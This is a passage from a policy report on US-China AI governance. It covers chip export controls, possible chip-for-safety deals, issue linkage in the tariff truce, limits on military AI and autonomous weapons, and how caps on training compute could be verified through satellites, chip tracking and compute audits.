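On 16 November the Commerce Department addressed a gap in the earlier rules, which had let Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysian or Thai data centres without importing them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to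 US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. His remark suggests that rented access to the better chips mattered more to Chinese developers than permission to buy the H200.

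### Could the United States trade chips for safety?

Some proposals would make access to chips depend on good conduct. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate their frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that do the same, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them. He took the name from Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered civil nuclear technology to other countries.

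Others would attach conditions to the chip itself. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location, such as timing their replies to a trusted computer. The purpose is to catch smugglers, but knowing where the chips are would also give a government a better idea of where someone could train a large model. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in a chip made for China, citing American calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that there were any. Access to chips is a weaker reward if the buyer thinks the safety condition is a spying device.

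The January licences did not require Chinese buyers to do anything about the safety of their models. Washington could have required buyers to run an agreed test before releasing a model, or to report serious incidents, and could have enforced this by stopping the next shipment. Companies already had to accept screening and laboratory tests, so a safety condition would not have needed a new system.

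Whether Beijing would accept such a deal depends on how badly it wants the chips. Charlie Andrade's essay in China Focus takes three conditions for economic pressure from the political scientist William Norris: the side applying pressure must need the trade less than the target does, the target must have no good substitute, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. A request to test models for dangerous capabilities easily meets the last condition, since China could keep making its own chips. The H200 meets the other two poorly. The Straits Times reported that Bessent himself spoke of a "paucity of orders".

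The newest American chips would be a much better reward, but Washington bars their sale to China. Smuggling also makes legal access less valuable. The Indian Express described a study that found numerical patterns in published Chinese models suggesting that developers trained them on banned Nvidia chips.

A control meant to preserve a lead is also unusually hard to sell. Suppose that access to the best chips is worth 10 to China. If the United States values its lead as much as China values catching up, granting access costs the United States 10. A safety commitment costs China 2 to keep and is worth 6 to the United States. Compare paying for it with chips and paying for it with a tariff cut on furniture, which is worth 3 to China and costs the United States 1:

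| Payment for the safety commitment | China's net gain | America's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the best chips | 10 − 2 = 8 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| A tariff cut on furniture | 3 − 2 = 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

With these invented values, the United States refuses to trade chips for safety commitments, but both sides accept the furniture deal. Ordinary trade makes both countries richer, so they can share the gains, whereas a lead is valuable only because the other side doesn't have it. The chip deal would work if Washington came to fear unsafe Chinese models more than it valued its lead, which in this example means valuing protection from those models at more than 10.

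Chips also can't be taken back once they are delivered. If China stopped testing its models, the United States could cancel future deliveries, but Chinese companies would keep the chips they had and everything they had trained on them. Rented computing power would be easier to withdraw, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer the same day. The November rule therefore restricts the kind of access that would be easiest to exchange for safety commitments. It still leaves some room for such an exchange, because the Commerce Department considers licences case by case and data centres must already find out who owns their customers. A licence could also require safety tests.

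Washington has shown no interest in this. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, urged Trump before the September summit to preserve American leverage in technology instead of trading strategic advantages for short-term stability. Bessent left chip controls out of his proposal for an incident channel and said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

### A rule without a treaty

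The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, so it binds American and Chinese developers without any agreement from their governments. A model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate it, including by simulated attacks, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model.

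The United States and China don't have to trust each other for this to work. As long as the Commission treats both countries' developers alike, an American company that follows the rules won't lose European customers to a Chinese one that breaks them. Because each company answers to the Commission, neither needs to retaliate against the other.

Companies often follow strict European rules everywhere, a pattern that the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. This effect should be stronger for some AI rules than for others. A developer that tests a model for dangerous biological knowledge before releasing it in Europe has also tested the model that Americans use. But a developer can also switch on an output filter for European users alone, or not offer the model in Europe at all. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could handle images, and blamed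 unpredictable regulation.

There is little evidence so far of how well European rules work on Chinese developers. In August 2025, the Commission named the first signatories of its voluntary code for complying with the Act. They included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but no major Chinese developer. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign. European regulators can act against Chinese developers, as Italy's privacy authority did in January 2025 when it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. But a regulator can't take back model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

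The Act also leaves out most of what worries rival governments. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a state could avoid it by keeping its most dangerous model off the European market. European rules are also vulnerable to trade disputes. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

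### Does linkage make a safety promise stronger?

Making trade concessions depend on safety, an example of issue linkage, gives a state more to lose by cheating. In the repeated game described earlier, a state with a discount factor of 0.9 cheats if it can hide the violation for twelve periods, because cheating is worth about 38.7 to it and honesty is worth 30. If the other side also cancels a trade deal when it discovers the violation, the state loses the trade benefits from the thirteenth period on. For a deal worth 2 a period, that loss is about 5.6 in today's terms, less than the 8.7 the state gains by cheating. If the deal is worth more than about 3.1 a period, the state keeps its safety commitment too.

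So a trade relationship can support a safety commitment that would fail alone, but only if the relationship is large. This assumes that the victim of a violation would cancel the trade deal. Cancelling would hurt the victim too, and the Phase One deal gives some reason to doubt that a victim would do it.

Linkage also exposes the safety commitment to unrelated disputes. Suppose a safety agreement has a 5 percent chance of breaking down each year for its own reasons, and a trade agreement has a 30 percent chance. If the two are separate, the safety agreement has a 77 percent chance of lasting five years. If the collapse of either ends both, and the risks are independent, that chance falls to 13 percent. A government that expects the linked agreements to fail soon also has less to lose by cheating now.

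The two governments could try a one-way link, in which a state can lose trade benefits for a safety violation but can't suspend its safety commitment over a trade dispute. That would keep the penalty and make the safety commitment much less exposed to trade disputes. But a government that wanted to raise tariffs anyway would be tempted to find a safety violation, and if an incident went unreported, the governments could easily argue over whether anyone had known of it.

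### The tariff truce as a test

The truce that Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in October 2025 already links many issues. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China promised to suspend its newest rare-earth controls and retaliatory tariffs, stop shipments of chemicals used to make fentanyl, end investigations of American chip companies, and buy soybeans. The United States promised to cut a tariff by ten percentage points and suspend several other measures for a year.

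Most of these promises suspend a measure without repealing it. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had not dismantled its export control system, and that its ban on sales to American military users remained in force. Each side can therefore restore its restrictions quickly, which gives the other a reason to keep its promises.

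By the end of November 2026, the truce had survived several setbacks. In February, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) describes how the administration rebuilt them under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices, and on 25 November proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. According to The Standard, this rate matched the limit the leaders had agreed on.

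The chip rule was a harder test. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the presidents and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The rule took effect on 19 November. Five days later, Beijing extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, choosing, at least for now, not to use an obvious means of retaliation. This is encouraging because it suggests that a single dispute need not end every linked promise.

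The purchase promises have fared worse. China agreed in May to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year on top of its soybean commitments, with a smaller amount due for 2026. But its purchases of farm goods other than soybeans were heading for a seven-year low, according to a Reuters analysis cited in The Straits Times' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026). Beijing said it would buy more only after both sides cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) from May lists the purchases without that condition. Each side can therefore claim to be waiting for the other, a dispute that is more likely when governments summarize a deal separately.

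The Board of Trade is supposed to settle such problems. Under its working procedures, deputies meet at least once a quarter and can set up working groups, according to Financial Express' *China, US discuss $30 billion in reciprocal tariff cuts*. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called $30 billion "a good amount to build confidence", NTD's *US Seeks Public Comment on New Trade Board With China* reported. That is close to Jervis's advice to begin with small exchanges. But Global Trade Alert (2026), which tracks trade measures, recorded no start date for the cuts, so the exchange had not yet taken place.

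The board handles only non-sensitive goods, so it has no authority over chips or AI. But Bessent, who helps oversee it, also leads the AI dialogue. The Commerce Department said the Treasury, which he heads, and the National Security Council had written the November chip rule. Beijing might reasonably wonder whether the official who proposes to share warnings about AI accidents is also looking for ways to slow Chinese AI.

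The truce also lacks the WTO's measured penalties. Alongside the 20 percent tariff, Washington proposed a rate of up to 40 percent if talks fail. It has not said exactly what would trigger the higher rate. An unnamed official said it could follow if China didn't comply with last year's deal, according to Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*. If that deal also contained AI commitments, the same tariff could punish either a missing soybean shipment or a hidden AI incident, and Beijing might not know how to get it removed.

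The trade commitments are also getting shorter. In November 2025 the United States and China suspended their main restrictions for a year. A year later they extended the truce only to 10 January 2027, and China extended its rare-earth suspension to the same day, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reported. American hearings on the new tariffs begin on 25 January, two weeks after the truce is due to expire. If the incident channel expired with the truce, the two governments would now be negotiating over whether to keep warning each other about escaped AI agents.

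## Which military limits on AI can rivals hold?

Neither government has published terms for the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit, so unlike the trade truce, it has no expiry date. The United States and China had made one such promise before, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Separate talks in Geneva cover weapons that pick their own targets. More than 100 states tried to open treaty negotiations there in November 2026 but failed.

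The nuclear promise is the easiest of these limits to keep, and a rule on autonomous weapons is the hardest. All of them are difficult to verify, so how easy each is to keep depends mainly on how much an armed force would gain by breaking it.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. The Chinese readout had almost the same line, and both included a statement that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had made this commitment to human control in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match it. Russia does not appear to have done so. The dialogue on nuclear risks that the three powers promised in Shenzhen would be an obvious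 place to ask again.

Neither government can verify the promise, since neither would show a rival how a launch order travels from the leader to a missile crew. But each would probably keep it anyway, because a leader who handed the decision to a machine would give up his most important power. The Chinese Communist Party has also always kept its nuclear weapons under tight central control.

Warning systems also raise false alarms. On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Suppose a warning program never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and a real attack begins on one day in a million. About 99 of every 100 alarms would then be false, and a state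 that launched automatically on an alarm would almost certainly be starting a nuclear war by mistake.

If one side cheats, the other has little reason to do the same. If China automated its launch decision, Americans would be in more danger, but automating the American decision too would only add to it. The promise is therefore close to what Keohane calls harmony, and it is easy to keep partly because it changes so little.

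A state might still want to automate nuclear launch if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, for this reason. Once the leaders had switched it on, a few officers in a bunker could order a launch if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and the lines to Moscow were dead. Despite their fear of such an attack, Soviet planners rejected a fully automatic version and kept people in the last step, according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009).

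The Lima wording covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president with six minutes to decide might rely on software that rates an attack as 95 percent certain and recommends a response. This would still count as human control under the two readouts, though the president would have no time to find out how the software arrived at that rating.

### What did Bessent announce?

Bessent's television interview, which The Straits Times reported, contains three different promises:

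| Bessent's words | What the promise would rule out |
|---|---|
| Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes | A drone choosing its own target, or even software choosing a route for supply trucks |
| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | A machine conducting a large attack by itself, but perhaps not a single drone strike |
| "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Only starting a large operation without a person |

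A general who ordered an invasion and left 10,000 drones to find their own targets would break the first promise but keep the third. Bessent was speaking live and probably didn't intend these distinctions, but in a dispute each government could choose the version that suited it.

"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the number of deaths or the importance of the target. Shooting down one aircraft near Taiwan would be small by the first two measures, but it could start a war.

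"Involved" is vaguer still. It could mean that an officer approves each target, watches and can stop an attack, or wrote the target list a week earlier. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an American army corps wanted to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with about 20 people, which leaves each person 72 seconds per decision. The same year, Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that they had often spent about 20 seconds on a target in Gaza proposed by a program called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli army replied that the program only helped analysts cross-check information. If the officers' account is right, a human was involved in each of those strikes, so a rule requiring human involvement would have restricted them very little.

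Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to start depending on AI recommendations unless governments specify which decisions people must make.

### Is there a Chinese version?

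VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the understanding. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi's call to keep AI in general "under human control". Xi had already used that phrase with Trump in September, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), so it isn't evidence of a new promise about armed forces.

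The omission is only weak evidence that Bessent was wrong, because Chinese readouts often leave out specifics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* pointed out that after the May summit, the White House fact sheet mentioned rare earths but China's main readout did not name them. Bessent's account also has a little support from Geneva, where American delegates at the weapons conference that week said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to the Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine, which cited the Guardian. But a discussion is weaker than an agreement, and this account also comes from the American side.

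Both armed forces would probably keep the narrowest version without any agreement, since few generals want a machine to start a large operation. The broadest version conflicts with what both are building. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June would protect human judgment and accountability in American military AI, but Congress had passed neither by late November. Beijing could learn more about American intentions from such a law than from an interview, because a later administration couldn't drop the law without a public vote.

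### The Geneva conference

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further approval once someone has activated it. That person may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Many military drones don't fit this definition because a pilot controls them by radio. Some weapons that do fit it contain no AI, such as the guns warships have carried since about 1980 that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

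Governments have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Supporters of a new protocol hoped that the review conference of 16–20 November 2026 would start negotiations on one:

| Mandate | Time allowed | Intended result |
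|---|---|---|
| Proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | 25 days in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Proposal by Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the committees | 15 days each in 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Text adopted on 21 November | Two years | "An instrument", with its legal status left open |

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a United Nations committee for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those resisting a timetable for binding rules, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The United States held that each state should impose its own controls, consistent with the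 existing laws of war.

Russia did the most to stop the proposals. It blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The conference settled on "elaborate" instead. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians had stalled deliberately while the Americans looked for a compromise. Both governments opposed a binding treaty, though, and in September their delegations had removed from a draft the requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike, RBC-Ukraine reported. The removal is hard to reconcile with Bessent's statement two months later that humans should be involved in any military decision.

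The expert group can still recommend a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to one was "still open", Anews reported. Campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) saw the extension as two more years of delay.

### Where China stood

Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's report, lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one. It lists Britain, France and Germany as preferring a non-binding agreement, although France and Germany had joined 50 states in October in asking for a strict negotiating mandate. They may have changed position during the week, or the reports may simplify what they said.

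China gives up little by being open to limits on autonomous weapons while Russia and the United States object to them. It also defined the problem very narrowly in a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, which proposed to ban only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon had to meet five conditions at once to count as unacceptable. For example, humans must have no way to stop it after it starts, and it must be able to learn and extend its own abilities. The ban would therefore not cover a drone with an off switch, and hardly any army wants a drone without one.

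### What the consensus rule does

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopt a text only if none of the 128 objects. If each had a 1 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others, a text would pass only 28 percent of the time. In practice, the objections come from a few military powers, which can keep objecting until the text requires nothing of them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the Guardian reported that the convention had produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is roughly right, excluding a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

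States that want stronger rules can negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, so states that take this route get a clear rule that doesn't bind the rivals. The weak text from Geneva may matter more for relations between Washington and Beijing than a strong one that neither would sign.

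Russia tried to stop the other parties to the CCW from negotiating a rule, even though each party chooses which protocols to accept and Russia could have stayed out. This suggests it expected the rule to cause it some trouble anyway, for instance by making its weapons harder to export or its conduct easier to condemn. If Russia had thought unenforced rules were worthless, it would have had less reason to keep arguing until five in the morning.

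### Declarations outside the treaty

Governments have also tried voluntary promises. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under it, states should test their systems, train the people who use them, review the legality of new weapons and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it. The first version also included a call for human control over nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed that November did not.

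The Netherlands and South Korea began a second series of meetings in the same year, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The texts have attracted fewer great powers over time:

| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | No | No |
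| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | No |

China signed the first text, which was general, but declined to sign the more detailed one in Seoul. Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the third. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters there that governments were in a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves if an adversary didn't do the same.

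None of these texts has legal force, and each signatory decides for itself whether it is complying. They may still be useful to an officer or a weapons buyer who wants to know what careful practice looks like. They currently amount to very little as commitments between rivals, because no two of the three largest military powers have signed the same one since 2023.

### Why human control is hard to verify

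A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft. Suppose a drone's software finds a vehicle in its camera picture, sends the picture to an operator and waits for permission to attack. A programmer can make the drone autonomous by removing the wait, or by setting the software to treat ten seconds of silence as permission. Neither change is visible, so an inspector looking at the aircraft could hardly tell which kind it is.

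Reading a drone's software would help only briefly, because an army could install a different version the day after the inspectors left. The code would also show inspectors how the drone recognises its targets, and therefore how to hide from it. Some of what matters isn't in the code, such as how many drones one person supervises and whether a superior would punish that person for refusing a strike.

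Watching the weapon in use often doesn't settle the question either. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used armed drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, that could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish whether any of them had attacked that way, and experts still disagree about what happened.

Armies are most tempted to remove the human operator when the enemy is jamming the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time under manual control and 70 to 80 percent of the time when guided by software. At the midpoints of those ranges, hitting ten targets takes about 67 manually controlled drones or about 13 guided ones. A person still chose the target, but an army with these drones already has most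 of the technology it needs to let the drone choose.

Cheating would hurt the other side only gradually. If a state secretly removed human approval from its drones, its rival would lose somewhat more equipment each week and could soon make the same change. A breakout is therefore less likely than with a hidden stock of missiles. Slow detection is the bigger problem, because the victim might never learn why the cheater's drones had improved.

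### What could be checked instead?

Rivals can look for evidence that a state has organised its forces around human control, even if they can't prove that it used that control in a particular strike:

| Evidence | What it could show | How a state could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and standing orders | Who must approve an attack, and under what conditions | Issue different orders in secret |
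| Test records | What the weapon does when it loses its radio link | Test one version and deploy another |
| Exercises with foreign observers | How many weapons each person supervises | Behave differently when watched |
| Records of approvals | When a person approved a particular strike | Have the software invent the approvals |
| Conduct after an incident | Whether the state investigates and changes its practice | Blame the operator |

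Observing military exercises may be the most useful measure here, because the ratio of people to weapons is hard to disguise. If ten operators are running 500 attacking drones, they are not considering each target carefully, whatever the doctrine requires. The 1986 Stockholm agreement set a precedent by committing the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states to announce large military exercises in Europe in advance and to invite observers.

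In a 2013 paper on verifying a ban on autonomous weapons, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to make records of approvals harder to alter unnoticed. An army would record each decision to attack and compute the record's hash, a short string of characters that would change if anyone edited the record. It would deposit the hashes with an outside body but keep the records secret. After a disputed strike, the army would show the relevant record, and the outside body would check whether it still produced the same hash. A match proves that nobody changed the record after the hash was deposited, but not that the record was true when the army made it.

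Rivals can learn a lot about a state's commitment to human control of weapons from how it responds to a mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both governments later published findings about how the system had misidentified friendly aircraft and how little time the crews had to overrule it. Allies had good reasons to be open with each other, and a rival would probably publish much less. But a state that paused the use of a weapon after an accident would give up some military value, which a state only pretending to care about human control would be reluctant to do.

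### Do unverified rules restrain armies?

Armies have sometimes kept rules that nobody could enforce. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas but did not provide for inspections. Germany and Britain both had large stocks of gas in the Second World War, but neither used it against the other on the battlefield. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections either, and no army appears to have used such lasers systematically since.

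Fear of retaliation explains part of this. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and Japan gassed Chinese troops, and neither victim could retaliate with gas. The laser ban was also easy to accept because few armies depended on the weapon.

Other rules collapsed soon after war began. In 1936 the main naval powers, including Germany by the end of the year, agreed that submarines must not sink a merchant ship before putting its crew in a place of safety. But a submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to sink. Germany abandoned the rule within months of the outbreak of war, and the United States did so within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

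Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compared these cases and found that whether the forbidden act suited the way a military already planned to fight predicted restraint better than the clarity and strength of the rule. The German army was planning fast advances, which gas would have slowed. The American navy found that sinking merchant ships was the best use of its submarines.

By that test, a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is likely to last, but one requiring human approval of drone strikes is unlikely to survive a war with heavy jamming. Recent evidence is consistent with this, though it comes largely from companies and governments with something to gain. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had carried out some attacks without a human operator. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that the V2U, a Russian drone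 it had taken apart, could search for and select targets by itself. Military pressure has also weakened rules on older weapons. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack.

There is also some evidence of restraint. RBC-Ukraine reported that Ukrainian manufacturers expect reconnaissance drones to fly without operators soon, but expect people to keep deciding whether to strike. Armies have a selfish reason for this, since a drone that mistakes its own side's vehicles for the enemy's may destroy them. That reason will weaken as recognition software improves.

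The United States and China could avoid the hardest case by starting with a peacetime rule. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous ships and aircraft, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. It might require uncrewed craft to keep a certain distance from the other side's ships and never to fire first. Each navy could check compliance by watching the other's drones, without examining their software. Radio links usually work in peacetime, so a navy would also give up much less than in wartime by leaving the decision to fire with a person.

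## Could limits on training AI models be verified?

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so a cap on training is easier to check than most limits on military AI, as long as the cap is high. An army can change a drone's software overnight, for example, without any visible sign. If two governments let inspectors into their data centres, they could probably catch a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A run a hundred times smaller would be much harder to find, and most of the instruments for checking what chips are doing are still designs or laboratory experiments.

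An inspector would have to establish where the AI chips are and what they are running, and confirm that neither state has a large hidden stock. Even perfect records from every declared data centre are of little use if a state also has an undeclared one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides the task similarly, into checking the uses of computing power that a state declares and looking for uses that it doesn't.

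### How many chips does a training run need?

Whether limits on training could be verified depends on the size of the run and how long the developer is willing to wait. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, roughly 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100. In 90 days, one chip does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs about 45 megawatts (MW), enough for more than 30,000 American homes.

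| Size of the run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW |

Proposed limits cover this whole range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international rules on AI. Four of them would ban training runs above a set size, which is 10²⁴ FLOP in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two.

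Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 MW. They estimate that a 10 MW site holds 10,000 chips as powerful as the H100. Such a site could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Satellites would therefore probably find a single site used for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, but might miss one used for a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

The main clue to a data centre is its cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs rows of tall cooling towers, which buildings of that size rarely have. At 1 MW, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records can also be inconclusive, because a constant 10 MW load could come from a factory or a bitcoin mine, and a 0.1 MW load is hard to pick out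 among those of millions of ordinary businesses.

The 10 MW figure comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer. His program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better, but they would also have to find sites that someone was trying to hide, which Clymer's program did not have to do.

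A state could cheat with fewer chips by training more slowly. A 10²⁶ FLOP run that takes a year instead of 90 days needs about 8,000 chips and 11 MW, close to the limit of what satellites reliably find. The state could also finish in 90 days by splitting the run among a hundred sites with 320 chips each. This is inefficient because distant sites exchange data slowly, but the methods are improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

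### Where are the chips?

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each AI chip as it leaves the factory and track it to a data centre. Chinese factories also make AI chips, so inspectors would need access to them too.

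For chips already in use, each state would declare its data centres, and inspectors would visit them, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Governments could start immediately, but the inspectors would see each site's layout and security.

Timed replies, the method already proposed for catching smugglers, could also confirm a chip's rough location remotely. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal is sent, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the computer that sent it, because nothing travels faster than light. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, so a state that extracted the key could have another computer reply in the chip's place.

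The chips that already exist are the weak point in verifying limits on training. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten count about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but had matched only 15 percent of the total to particular data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. By the arithmetic above, a million chips could carry out about thirty training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. An inspector couldn't assume that the missing chips were doing ordinary commercial work, though most of them probably are.

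If inspectors track all new chips, they need to find existing chips only once, when the agreement begins. Any chips they missed would become slower relative to new ones each year, but could still be used to exceed a cap set in FLOP.

### What are the chips running?

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they can audit its computing time. The operator records every job, the inspectors check the records, and both sides work out whether the unexplained time would be enough for a prohibited training run.

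A site with 50,000 chips has 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million, so inspectors can rule one out at that site by accounting for only 36 percent of those chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 0.7 million chip-hours. To rule that out, inspectors must account for more than 99 percent, and a small measurement error could hide the whole run.

Inspectors could check the records by repeating a random sample of the jobs. If 1 percent of the entries are false, 300 random repeats have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But the repeats must run on computers that both governments trust not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests repeating the work on several different kinds of machine, so that a cheater would have to corrupt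 all of them.

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, or "layers", that could each support such an audit. The table adds on-site inspections:

| Source of evidence | What it could detect | What it could expose | How a cheat might defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Code or models that differ from the declared ones | Anything on the chip, if the feature has a hidden flaw | Extract the chip's key, or tamper with the chip in the factory | Some are on sale but may not withstand a state |
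| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Models and data, if the analysis leaks | Hide messages in ordinary traffic | Designs |
| Power meters and other sensors | Activity that doesn't fit the declared work | How busy the site is, and with what | Disguise the work or corrupt the comparison data | Laboratory tests |
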